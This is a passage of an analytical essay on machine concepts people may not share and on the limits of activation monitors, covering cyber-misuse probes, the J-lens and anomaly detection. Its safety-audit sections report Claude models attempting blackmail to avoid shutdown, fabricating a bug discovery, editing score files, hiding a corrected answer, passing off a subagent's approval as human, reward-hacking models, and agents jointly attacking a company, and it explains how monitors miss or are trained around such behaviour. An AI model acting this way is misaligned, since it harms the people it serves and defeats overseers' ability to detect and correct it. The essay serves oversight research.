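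These figures describe joint span, and a direction counts towards the rank however little the activations vary along it. The comparison is also between two sets of positions, both run through AlphaZero's network, so it doesn't compare what people and AlphaZero understand. If a grandmaster happened to reach a position that AlphaZero understands and people don't, the relevant direction would count as human. Conversely, people may understand positions that don't come up in their games.

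### Finding concepts and teaching them

To find individual concepts, the team used positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one continuation to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation at step *t* of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of a worse line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

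A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities, so a working version needs a minimum gap. Suppose the gap is 1, activations have two numbers, and the preferred line's activations exceed the worse line's by (1, 4) at the first step and (0, 4) at the second. The solution is (0, 0.25), which gives the first number no weight because that number differs between the lines only at the first step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequalities are reversed.

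This is a convex problem, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. But one position gives far fewer inequalities than layer 19 has dimensions, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them. Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off at later moves to rule out some accidental solutions, then used filters to remove the rest.

They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each candidate concept, they then collected prototypes, which are other positions where the concept's vector separates the preferred line from a worse one.

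The teachability filter used a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the others. Students trained on prototypes learned much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

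For the novelty filter, the team rebuilt each concept vector from *k* directions taken from the human games, and again from *k* directions taken from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The test is weaker than its name suggests, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which favours AlphaZero's directions, and because a concept passes even if the error from the human directions is only slightly larger.

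Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
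| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal version lists the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 matches both its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the 44% in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The players' overall score rose from 25% to 46%.

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with this pattern of rises and falls across 13 concepts it can't be much below 0.3.

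The players may also have learned something more general from AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that top players are less susceptible to it. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have shown whether this happened. The researchers used such a control for the artificial students but not for the grandmasters.

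One puzzle shows what a machine-only concept can look like. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Later in its line, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better, but it would lose without the pawn advance. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmaster had not thought to use it this way.

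If the gains are real, experts can learn these concepts from examples. The study gives no clear evidence of concepts that people cannot learn. The players did not improve on five concepts, but four test puzzles are far too few to show that a concept is unlearnable.

### Patterns in images that nobody can see

Image classifiers also rely on distinctions that people don't make. An attacker can make a classifier call a dog a cat by changing the photograph so slightly that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well. People can't make sense of these patterns, and tiny changes to an image can destroy them.

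A useful pattern can be invisible to people. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In pictures of cats, each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter or darker than normal, according to a fixed pattern, and in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the two apart, but adding up all 10,000 with the right signs identifies the animal 98% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 units toward the dog pattern turns a typical cat picture into a typical dog picture.

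*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises two results from the experiments. First, networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural images. In one version, each training image had the label the attacker had aimed for, so what people saw in the image didn't help predict the label. Second, removing non-robust features from the training data made networks less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on natural images. So non-robust features contribute to accuracy, and the features people can see don't fully replace them.

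Later work disputes how far features of the data explain adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one network's weights and use no feature of the data. Such attacks reveal errors in the network rather than concepts it has learned. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes another mechanism, in which features share dimensions, so a small change to one also affects others.

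The two explanations may be connected. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training a network to resist attacks makes it drop features, so the remaining features need to overlap less. In synthetic data, where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those features.

Non-robust features are best classed as concepts that need a long description. The rule in the cat example takes 10,000 signs to write down, but it uses only addition. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that limited visual acuity may keep people from recognising such patterns. It also cites experiments in which people matched the machine's labels for some kinds of adversarial image well above chance, so there is no sharp boundary between the patterns people can recognise and those they can't.

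### Traits hidden in number sequences

Language models can pass traits to each other through data that look meaningless. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the usual set-up, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same original model as the teacher. It never sees the instruction about cats, but after training it often names the cat as its favourite animal.

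How often this happens depends heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a chosen rank. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights freely.

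In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found a different pattern, with the effect strongest at rank 1 and weaker at higher ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences, the rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student with unrestricted training. Penalising large weight changes and using more data also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues conclude that the cause is regularisation in general, which favours simple solutions, rather than anything specific to LoRA.

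However, the effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, compared with 9% before any training.

Numbers can transmit a love of cats because training on them moves the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this geometrically. Let Δ be the change in weights that would turn the original model into the biased teacher, and δ the change that training on the teacher's data makes in the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

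‖δ‖² − 2(δ · Δ)

For example, if Δ is (1, 0) and δ is (0.1, 0.2), the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.85. Most of the student's change is unrelated to the bias, but a small part is in the direction of Δ. This also suggests why transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, since a different model's weights might not have a matching direction.

One model passes an ordinary trait to the other, and only the trait's trace in the numbers is strange. That trace can also be translated back into words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) starts from the fact that, in theory, no prompt predicts the teacher's numbers better than the one the teacher received. The method first learns a list of vectors that replaces the prompt and makes the numbers as predictable as possible. It then has the model put those vectors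 into words, and keeps the sentences that predict the numbers best.

The resulting prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. They closed about three quarters of the gap in prediction loss between no prompt and the true prompt. Seven other prompt-search methods never produced a prompt naming the animal.

Subliminal learning of this kind is therefore an example of a familiar concept in unfamiliar coordinates. But the experiments began with a trait that someone had described in words, and a search that returns sentences can't find a trait if no sentence describes it.

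### The case for xeno-representations

None of these examples shows a distinction that people could never grasp. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may contain such distinctions, which it calls xeno-representations. It defines M as the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Xeno-representations are the rest of M. Unlike the H in the AlphaZero study, this H excludes human concepts that the model lacks.

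They count an internal structure as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity across contexts and reproducibly takes part in the model's computation. They never say how closely a human concept must match a representation to be adequate. Schut and colleagues described one of AlphaZero's concepts as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but warned that this description might not capture the concept's full depth. Whether that concept lies in H depends on how close a match is required.

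The formal part of the paper is a cardinality argument, which compares the sizes of two infinite sets. The paper treats the model's possible activations as an infinite set, and each subset of them as a property that an activation either has or lacks. People can describe properties only in finite strings of symbols, which can all be put in a numbered list. An infinite set has too many subsets to list this way, so some properties have no description.

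Cantor's diagonal method shows why. Given an endless sequence of different activations, we can define a property that the first activation has exactly when the first description on the list does not apply to it, the second activation has exactly when the second description does not apply to it, and so on. This property differs from every described property for at least one activation, so no description on the list matches it.

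The argument is valid, but it has little to do with language models, because it applies equally to the possible temperatures of a cup of tea. Most sets of temperatures have no finite description either, and that doesn't show that tea contains concepts people lack. Pierucci and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a model's representations are a small selection from the possible properties, and that only experiments can show whether the selection includes any that people can't describe.

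They also acknowledge that real networks store numbers with finite precision. Every property then has a finite description, so the infinite gap becomes a question of how long the descriptions are. An activation made of 1,000 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The number of properties is 2 raised to that number, and nearly all of them have descriptions too long for anyone to read.

However, training doesn't select from all these properties. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Those weights and a short program determine every distinction the model computes, so each distinction has a finite description, though perhaps an extremely long one.

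The cardinality argument proves that some properties cannot be designated by any finite string. Any xeno-representation that researchers identified would already have such a string, such as its coordinates or the procedure that detects it, so the properties that the argument proves to exist are not the ones Pierucci and colleagues hope to find. They could reply that a list of weights designates a distinction without explaining what it means, and they themselves insist that designating a representation is different from interpreting it in human terms. This reply would not change the conclusion, because the cardinality argument is only about which properties a finite string can designate.

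### How to look for one, and whether anyone has

The search programme doesn't depend on the cardinality argument. It starts from structures inside the model instead of labels that people supply. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

- researchers can find the same structure again in many contexts;
- changing it has specific effects on the model that equally large random changes don't have;
- attempts to put it into words give poor or inconsistent answers while the structure itself stays stable.

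Researchers would choose candidates on one set of data and test them on another, because a search through millions of directions will find some striking effects by chance. They could also measure a candidate's geometry, such as its dimension and its distances from other representations, before they knew what it meant.

This is a sensible plan for finding important representations that nobody understands yet, but it can't show that a candidate has no human counterpart. Failure to find one can have more ordinary causes, as with SAE features that get low description scores. A further test would be to show people examples, as Schut and colleagues did, and see whether they learn to sort new ones. Even if they repeatedly failed, that would show only that those people did not learn the concept from that teaching.

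The paper doesn't demonstrate any xeno-representations. The examples it lists are explicitly hypothetical, and some wouldn't qualify. For instance, the "echoid" makes distant tokens more likely to share a letter, an effect the paper says people can describe completely. The paper also discusses cases in which Claude's stated reasons may not have matched its internal state, but warns against treating these as evidence.

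Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that a model might give meaning to points between unrelated concepts, such as halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They accept that such a point is interesting only if the model uses it. The experiments on weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B make this seem less likely, because even the points between neighbouring days seemed to represent nothing in particular.

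If xeno-representations exist, one might expect interpretability researchers to have found some. Pierucci and colleagues compare the absence of such findings to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected extraterrestrial civilisations. They answer that researchers mostly search for concepts they already have, and judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can label the results. This bias is a good reason not to treat the familiar findings as a representative sample, but it is not evidence that xeno-representations exist.

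### Why models' concepts may stay close to ours

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the most useful regularities they can pick up. For this reason, Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between model and human concepts. The overlap needn't be complete, because text also contains patterns that its writers never noticed. For example, a writer may use common words at characteristic frequencies. A model could use these frequencies to predict the next word, even though neither the writer nor their readers have a concept for the pattern. People would understand the pattern once someone described it.

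Training that rewards success instead of imitation does less to keep a model's concepts close to human ones. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained to cooperate invented codes that worked well but were very hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents began with human language and drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for the task. An opaque code can still carry familiar content, as the number sequences did, so these results don't show that the agents' concepts were foreign.

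AlphaZero is a more direct test because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts from the trained network, and that an unsupervised method found further factors that people could interpret. Some human chess concepts evidently come from the structure of the game rather than from human habits of thought.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the fall in accuracy doesn't establish that. The deeper layers may have discarded the information after using it, or stored it in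 a form the researchers' methods miss.

A broader argument is that different systems converge because they model the same world. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models move towards a shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later corrected the standard similarity measures for the effects of model size. After the correction, the evidence for global convergence was much weaker, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Two models might agree, for instance, that a viola is most like a violin and a cello, but disagree about how far musical instruments are from kitchen tools. This revised view is known as the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

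Two models could share a distinction that no person makes, so linking their shared dimensions to human concepts requires separate evidence. Some comes from vision, where models that shared more dimensions with other models also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques. This makes it less likely that primates lack the dimensions that models share, but we can infer little from it about dimensions found in only one model.

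People can also extend their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that mermaids and centaurs are not xeno-representations, because anyone who knows the parts can understand the combination. People can also have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference too. Familiar concepts can be combined in so many ways that a new distinction in a model may well be a combination nobody has needed before. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice is plausibly an example.

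People may be able to describe a combination of concepts but not recognise it. For example, a feature might be active whenever an odd number of thirty familiar conditions hold. The rule fits in one sentence and a computer can check it instantly, but nobody could tell at a glance whether it applied to a page of text. Seeing similar examples wouldn't help much either, because changing any one condition reverses the answer. A model could rely on many such features even if people could understand every concept it has.

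## What do oversight tools miss when they look only for concepts people can name?

Most tools for monitoring a model's activations start from a description a person has written, such as a policy, a definition or a list of words. Many of them detect the concepts in that description well, but their published error rates include only missed cases that the description covers. An overseer therefore can't use those rates to estimate how much harmful behaviour falls outside it.

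### Where the labels come from

Training a probe requires examples that someone has sorted into categories. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam-501B, a language model from Reflection AI. At every token, the probe uses Beam's activations to score whether the user is requesting, or Beam is giving, help with a cyberattack. The probe has only about 350,000 adjustable weights.

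Much of its training data came from a language model acting as an automated attacker, which pursued harmful and harmless goals in long conversations. Two public catalogues of hacking techniques guided the choice of goals. Another language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches, and a chunk got a label only if every branch it followed led to the same verdict. No person labelled the chunks, but the people who wrote the policy had decided what counts as harm.

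Persona vectors, which are concept vectors for character traits, also depend on people. Pierucci and colleagues explain that researchers start with a description of a recognisable trait, such as flattering the user, and create examples that do and don't elicit it.

The J-lens needs no labelled examples, but it still depends on labels because its vocabulary consists of single tokens and somebody has to decide which words count as a warning.

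### What labelled probes catch

Alfano and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations chosen to be difficult. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new conversations. Kimi K3, a language model that monitored the text instead of the activations, caught 72.7%. The probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users and one extra processor.

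The team also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% if an attack counts as blocked whenever the probe flags it by the end of Beam's response. This count is generous because a flag at the last token comes after Beam has given most of its help.

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the probe flags 93% of those and 5% of the rest. It will raise 93 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The real ratio should be better, because ordinary conversations are presumably easier to clear than those in the difficult set. Developers also often use a probe as a first filter and pass the conversations it flags to a slower, more accurate model.

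Beaglehole and colleagues trained probes to detect concepts using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. Their hallucination detector for Llama 3.1 8B was much more accurate on one test than on another, though both were described as tests for hallucinations. On the first, it was 93.8% accurate, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. On the second, it was 68.4% accurate, compared with 54.3% for Llama itself, which didn't catch any hallucinations.

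A probe can also fail when its inputs change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the effort to use probes against misuse of Google's models. The probes were effective and took little compute, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

### What the J-lens showed in safety audits

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six scenarios from safety tests of Claude. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. While Claude was reading about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, it showed "threat" and "survival". Just before Claude's reply, it showed "leverage" again, along with "threatening", so the idea of blackmail was already readable.

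The readings also included "fake" and "fictional", and Claude usually said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. To find out whether this recognition restrained it, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark" from the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the change.

| | Claude said it was a test | Claude attempted blackmail |
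|---|---|---|
| No change | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| 28 directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, because a model that attempted blackmail in 7% of runs would almost never produce 180 runs without it. But the researchers compared the altered runs only with undisturbed ones, so removing 28 unrelated words might also have had some effect. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused, arguing that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one of its reasons for behaving well. Still, a tester who saw only the 180 runs without blackmail would have underestimated the risk.

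In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. Its reply ignored them without comment, while the J-lens showed "injection" and "fraud". The other four scenarios involved Claude Opus 4.6:

- it failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery;
- it edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system;
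- it replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and didn't say so;
- it had a subordinate agent approve an action, then treated the approval as if a person had given it.

In all four, words such as "fake", "manipulation" or "secret" appeared in the J-lens readings where nothing in the nearby text suggested them. But we can't estimate a miss rate from six selected cases.

The researchers then tested two models in which other teams had implanted misaligned aims. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become misaligned more broadly. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "trick" and "secretly" ranked among its top ten J-lens readings when its answer began with "I". These words were essentially absent in a comparison model without the harmful training. The other model had a hidden aim of pleasing the automated judges used in its training, which it had learned to treat as having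 certain biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 readings even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared in the comparison model.

These detections are impressive, but the researchers already knew the aims and chose which words to count. In the second model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among words like "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily have missed them.

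A test with an automated auditor has a similar limit. The auditor, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, judged 18 claims about what Claude was representing in six transcripts. In four of the six cases, it did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder, even though the correct answers came from a study that used those autoencoders. In a case of cheating for reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens instead of 10, because it found words such as "reward" and "contestant" but could not tell what they meant together. The auditor received the claims in advance, so the test shows whether a tool can help confirm a suspicion but not whether it can help an auditor form one.

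Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple score for whether a model recognizes a test, based on the J-lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation". They compared it with the autoencoder's flags on Claude Opus 4.6. When they paired a flagged position with an unflagged one, the flagged position scored higher about 85% of the time. However, the autoencoder had flagged only 198 of some 94,000 positions. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about a quarter of the others, or more than 20,000. The score is therefore better suited to comparing whole sets of tests than to flagging individual positions.

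### When nobody thought of the label

A probe for cyber misuse may detect a new technique if it resembles the ones in the training data. The 93.1% figure is weak evidence that the probe would detect techniques that don't, because the same catalogues guided both the training examples and the test. The figure also excludes chunks that the labelling model could not classify, which are probably among the hardest.

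Sometimes people understand a danger but haven't set a monitor to look for it. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2026 incident investigated by METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. A monitor that scores each agent separately for deception has no label for a plan spread across hundreds of agents.

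It is hard to tell how common such gaps are, because searches that start from human labels mostly find human concepts. Suppose researchers look for 100 familiar concepts in a model and find 95. They would get the same result whether the model also used ten unfamiliar concepts or ten thousand, so the 95% success rate doesn't measure what share of the representations that affect the model's behaviour they have found.

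Overseers could get a better estimate by collecting failures discovered in other ways, such as through user complaints or server logs, and counting how many the monitor had flagged. The sample would still omit failures that nobody noticed, but it would not depend on the monitor's own labels.

### When a direction holds only part of the concept

Even with a good label, the direction found for a concept can miss much of it. When researchers removed a classifier's direction for gender from BERT, gender remained almost fully readable. The main danger for an overseer is that the missing part matters in a new setting.

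Beaglehole and colleagues took directions that detected hallucinations in question answering and applied them to a more general test. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hallucinations and is usually right when it flags one. F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.24 for logistic regression on the best single layer, and from 0.94 to 0.72 for their own method, which combines several layers. Accuracy partly hides the problem, since another method was 67% accurate on the general test but caught almost no hallucinations, with an F1 of only 0.025.

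The J-lens is also incomplete because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it lists active concepts without showing how they relate to each other. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" indicated that Claude had recognised an artificial situation. With the planted search results, the word indicated that Claude distrusted what it was reading, and when Claude inserted a bug, it indicated Claude's own deception. An automatic alarm based on single words would treat all three alike, although only the last is misconduct. A person can often tell them apart by reading the transcript.

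### When a behaviour is too practised to need words

Claude can break lines at the right length without any number appearing in its J-space, and it keeps writing Spanish after researchers have replaced "Spanish" with "French" there. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way if training has reinforced it often enough. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear in it. They also can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

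They don't demonstrate a harmful habit of this kind, and their model that cheats on coding tasks is mild evidence against it. Rewarding the model for cheating made the deception-related words more prominent. But the model had first trained on documents that described such cheating, and the words were already prominent before any rewards. A habit learned from rewards alone might leave a weaker trace. Researchers could test this by training a model without the documents and checking whether the words fade as the habit becomes stronger.

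An ordinary probe might still detect a practised behaviour. Probes were able to read properties such as verb tense from the part of Claude's activations outside the J-space, so a probe might also detect a habit of leaving out security checks. But someone would first have to suspect the habit and collect examples of it, so using both kinds of tool would help most with harms that someone has already thought of.

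### Must a dangerous plan leave traces that people can name?

There is reason to expect the harms that matter most to leave traces that people can name, because these harms happen in a human world. To blackmail an executive, a model has to represent the executive, the secret and the threat. To avoid being switched off, it has to represent the shutdown and probably the people who can order it. Planning for an unfamiliar situation also takes several steps, and when Claude answered questions that required an unstated intermediate step, it relied mostly on its J-space. A new, deliberate plan against people should therefore involve words that a monitor could find.

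This argument is strong for cases like the blackmail scenario and weaker for harm that doesn't involve a plan. A model that has learned to write slightly insecure code doesn't need to represent a victim. Finding words that fit a harmful plan is also weak evidence of one, because harmless tasks involve the same words. For example, an assistant that schedules server maintenance will often represent people, passwords and shutdowns. Overseers would need to know how the concepts combine, which the J-lens doesn't show.

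Pierucci and colleagues argue that the causes of an action need not be organised the way people describe it. They compare such descriptions to a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome. Researchers have found that utility functions fit language models' choices fairly well, but a good fit doesn't show what the model computes. Likewise, "self-preservation" may describe what an agent does, but the variable that drives the behaviour could be something nobody has a word for, such as a mixture of how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how much of the task is left.

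Even a familiar label can cover several things. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which three properties varied partly independently: a model's ability to detect a test, its tendency to change its behaviour as a result, and the presence of an internal direction that researchers can steer. A monitor could track one of these while another caused the behaviour.

They also describe a case in which a plausible explanation of a model's behaviour turned out to be unreliable, even though the case need not involve any concept foreign to people. Anthropic had told some Claude models that they were attacking a simulated network, but a configuration error let them reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Either the belief persisted despite the new evidence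 or it wasn't driving the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone.

But an overseer can often detect harm without knowing its cause. Suppose an unnamed variable drives a harmful action, and a deception probe responds in 90% of the cases where that variable is high. The probe will catch 90% of the harm. That correlation may weaken in a new setting, where the probe might catch only 30% and give no sign that anything had changed. Removing the deception direction also might not stop the behaviour. Training a model to avoid a monitor's alarms can change the signals the monitor relies on, so that the alarms stop while the behaviour continues. I find the argument from a human world more convincing about whether a deliberate plan can be detected at all, but Pierucci and colleagues' argument more convincing about whether a detector will keep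 working or a repair will last.

### Finding structures by their effects

Some methods postpone the label, as Pierucci and colleagues do in their proposed search for xeno-representations. An overseer could use the same approach to find any internal structure that affects behaviour. Let Z be the structure's level of activity and Y an outcome that researchers can measure, such as which tool an agent chooses. The structure has a causal effect if

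P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where "do" means that researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. To check that the effect is specific, they would compare two explanations of the results. According to one, any disturbance of that size would have done the same, and according to the other, this structure has an effect of its own. The Bayes factor is the probability of the results under the second explanation divided by their probability under the first. A factor of 20 would favour a specific effect strongly, and the structure could then serve as an alarm before anyone had named it.

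This method still requires people to choose which outcome to measure, so they label behaviour instead of activations. This is an advantage because it is easier to notice that an agent deletes files than to guess which concept makes it do so. But the method will miss any effect on behaviour that nobody measures.

The search can also take a lot of computation. In the blackmail experiment, the altered model attempted blackmail in 7% of runs. At that rate, it takes about 40 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Testing a million sparse autoencoder features this way would take about 40 million runs, not counting repeats to rule out chance. Removing features one at a time might also have missed the effect, because the researchers produced it by removing 28 directions together.

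### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can narrow the search by comparing two versions of a model and examining only what training changed. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a Claude model and to the base model Anthropic had trained it from. When a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the trained model's readings included "unsafe" and "dangerous" while it was still processing the message, whereas the base model's readings included "pain" and "feels".

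In another test, both models had to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, and both generally failed to keep it out of their J-space. "Damn" then appeared in 82% of the trained model's trials and 30% of the base model's. Few people would put "damn" on a list of words to monitor, so a comparison like this can suggest labels nobody had thought of.

Another experiment shows how much information people can lose when they filter the results of such a comparison. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted. To find out why, the researchers ranked tokens by how much their J-lens activation had risen and kept those related to ethics and reflection. They then removed the directions for these tokens from both the original and the trained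 model and graded each model's dishonesty from 0 to 1.

| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the words almost eliminated the difference between the two models on the bug reports, but only shrank it from 0.33 to 0.25 on the deceptive roles. Most of the improvement on the deceptive roles must depend on words the researchers had filtered out, or on changes that the J-lens can't show.

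A comparison also requires an earlier version that overseers trust. It can't expose a problem that both versions share, and a long training run may change so much that somebody has to choose which differences to examine.

### Flagging unusual activations

A monitor can also learn what activations look like in ordinary use and flag unusual ones. A standard method squares an activation's distance from the average along each principal component, divides it by the usual variance along that component, and adds up the results. Dividing by the variance keeps the high-variance components from dominating the total.

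The method needs no labels, but it has difficulty detecting changes along a single direction. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, if activations roughly follow bell curves, the total for an ordinary activation is about 1,000, give or take 45. Suppose a harmful intention shifts the activation along one direction by five times the usual spread. The shift adds only about 25 to the total, which is well within the normal variation. A probe for that direction would detect the shift easily, and much of a label's value is in identifying which direction to check.

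Unusual activations are also often harmless, since a rare language or a very long document can produce them. But a harmful behavior present in the reference data would count as normal.

### Deciding in advance where a concept goes

Developers could choose a concept's location before training instead of searching for it afterwards. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with a small network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and reconstructs them. During training, an extra loss term pulled examples labelled "red" towards a chosen direction. Fewer than 0.1% of the examples needed labels, and the network could arrange the other colours freely.

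Anchoring alone was not enough for clean removal. If removing red affects only reddish colours, a colour's similarity to red should predict how badly the network reconstructs it afterwards. After the researchers deleted the anchored direction, similarity to red explained only 37% of the variation in reconstruction error. They then added a term that pushed all colours away from the reserved dimension early in training, before red settled there, and the figure rose to 98%.

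This could help when a concept's estimated direction captures only part of it, but it isn't label-free, because developers still have to choose the concept in advance. Reserving a place for red in a colour network is also much easier than reserving one for deception in a language model, because deception takes many forms and the model could store some of them outside the reserved directions. A convincing test would be to anchor deception in a language model, delete the reserved directions, and check whether a new probe could still detect it.

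### How practitioners see the gap

Many researchers now treat these tools as useful but incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on partial understanding may fail unexpectedly. They also list false confidence as a risk of interpretability, since an overseer who trusts an incomplete tool may check less carefully in other ways.

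Developers are also relying more on such tools. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

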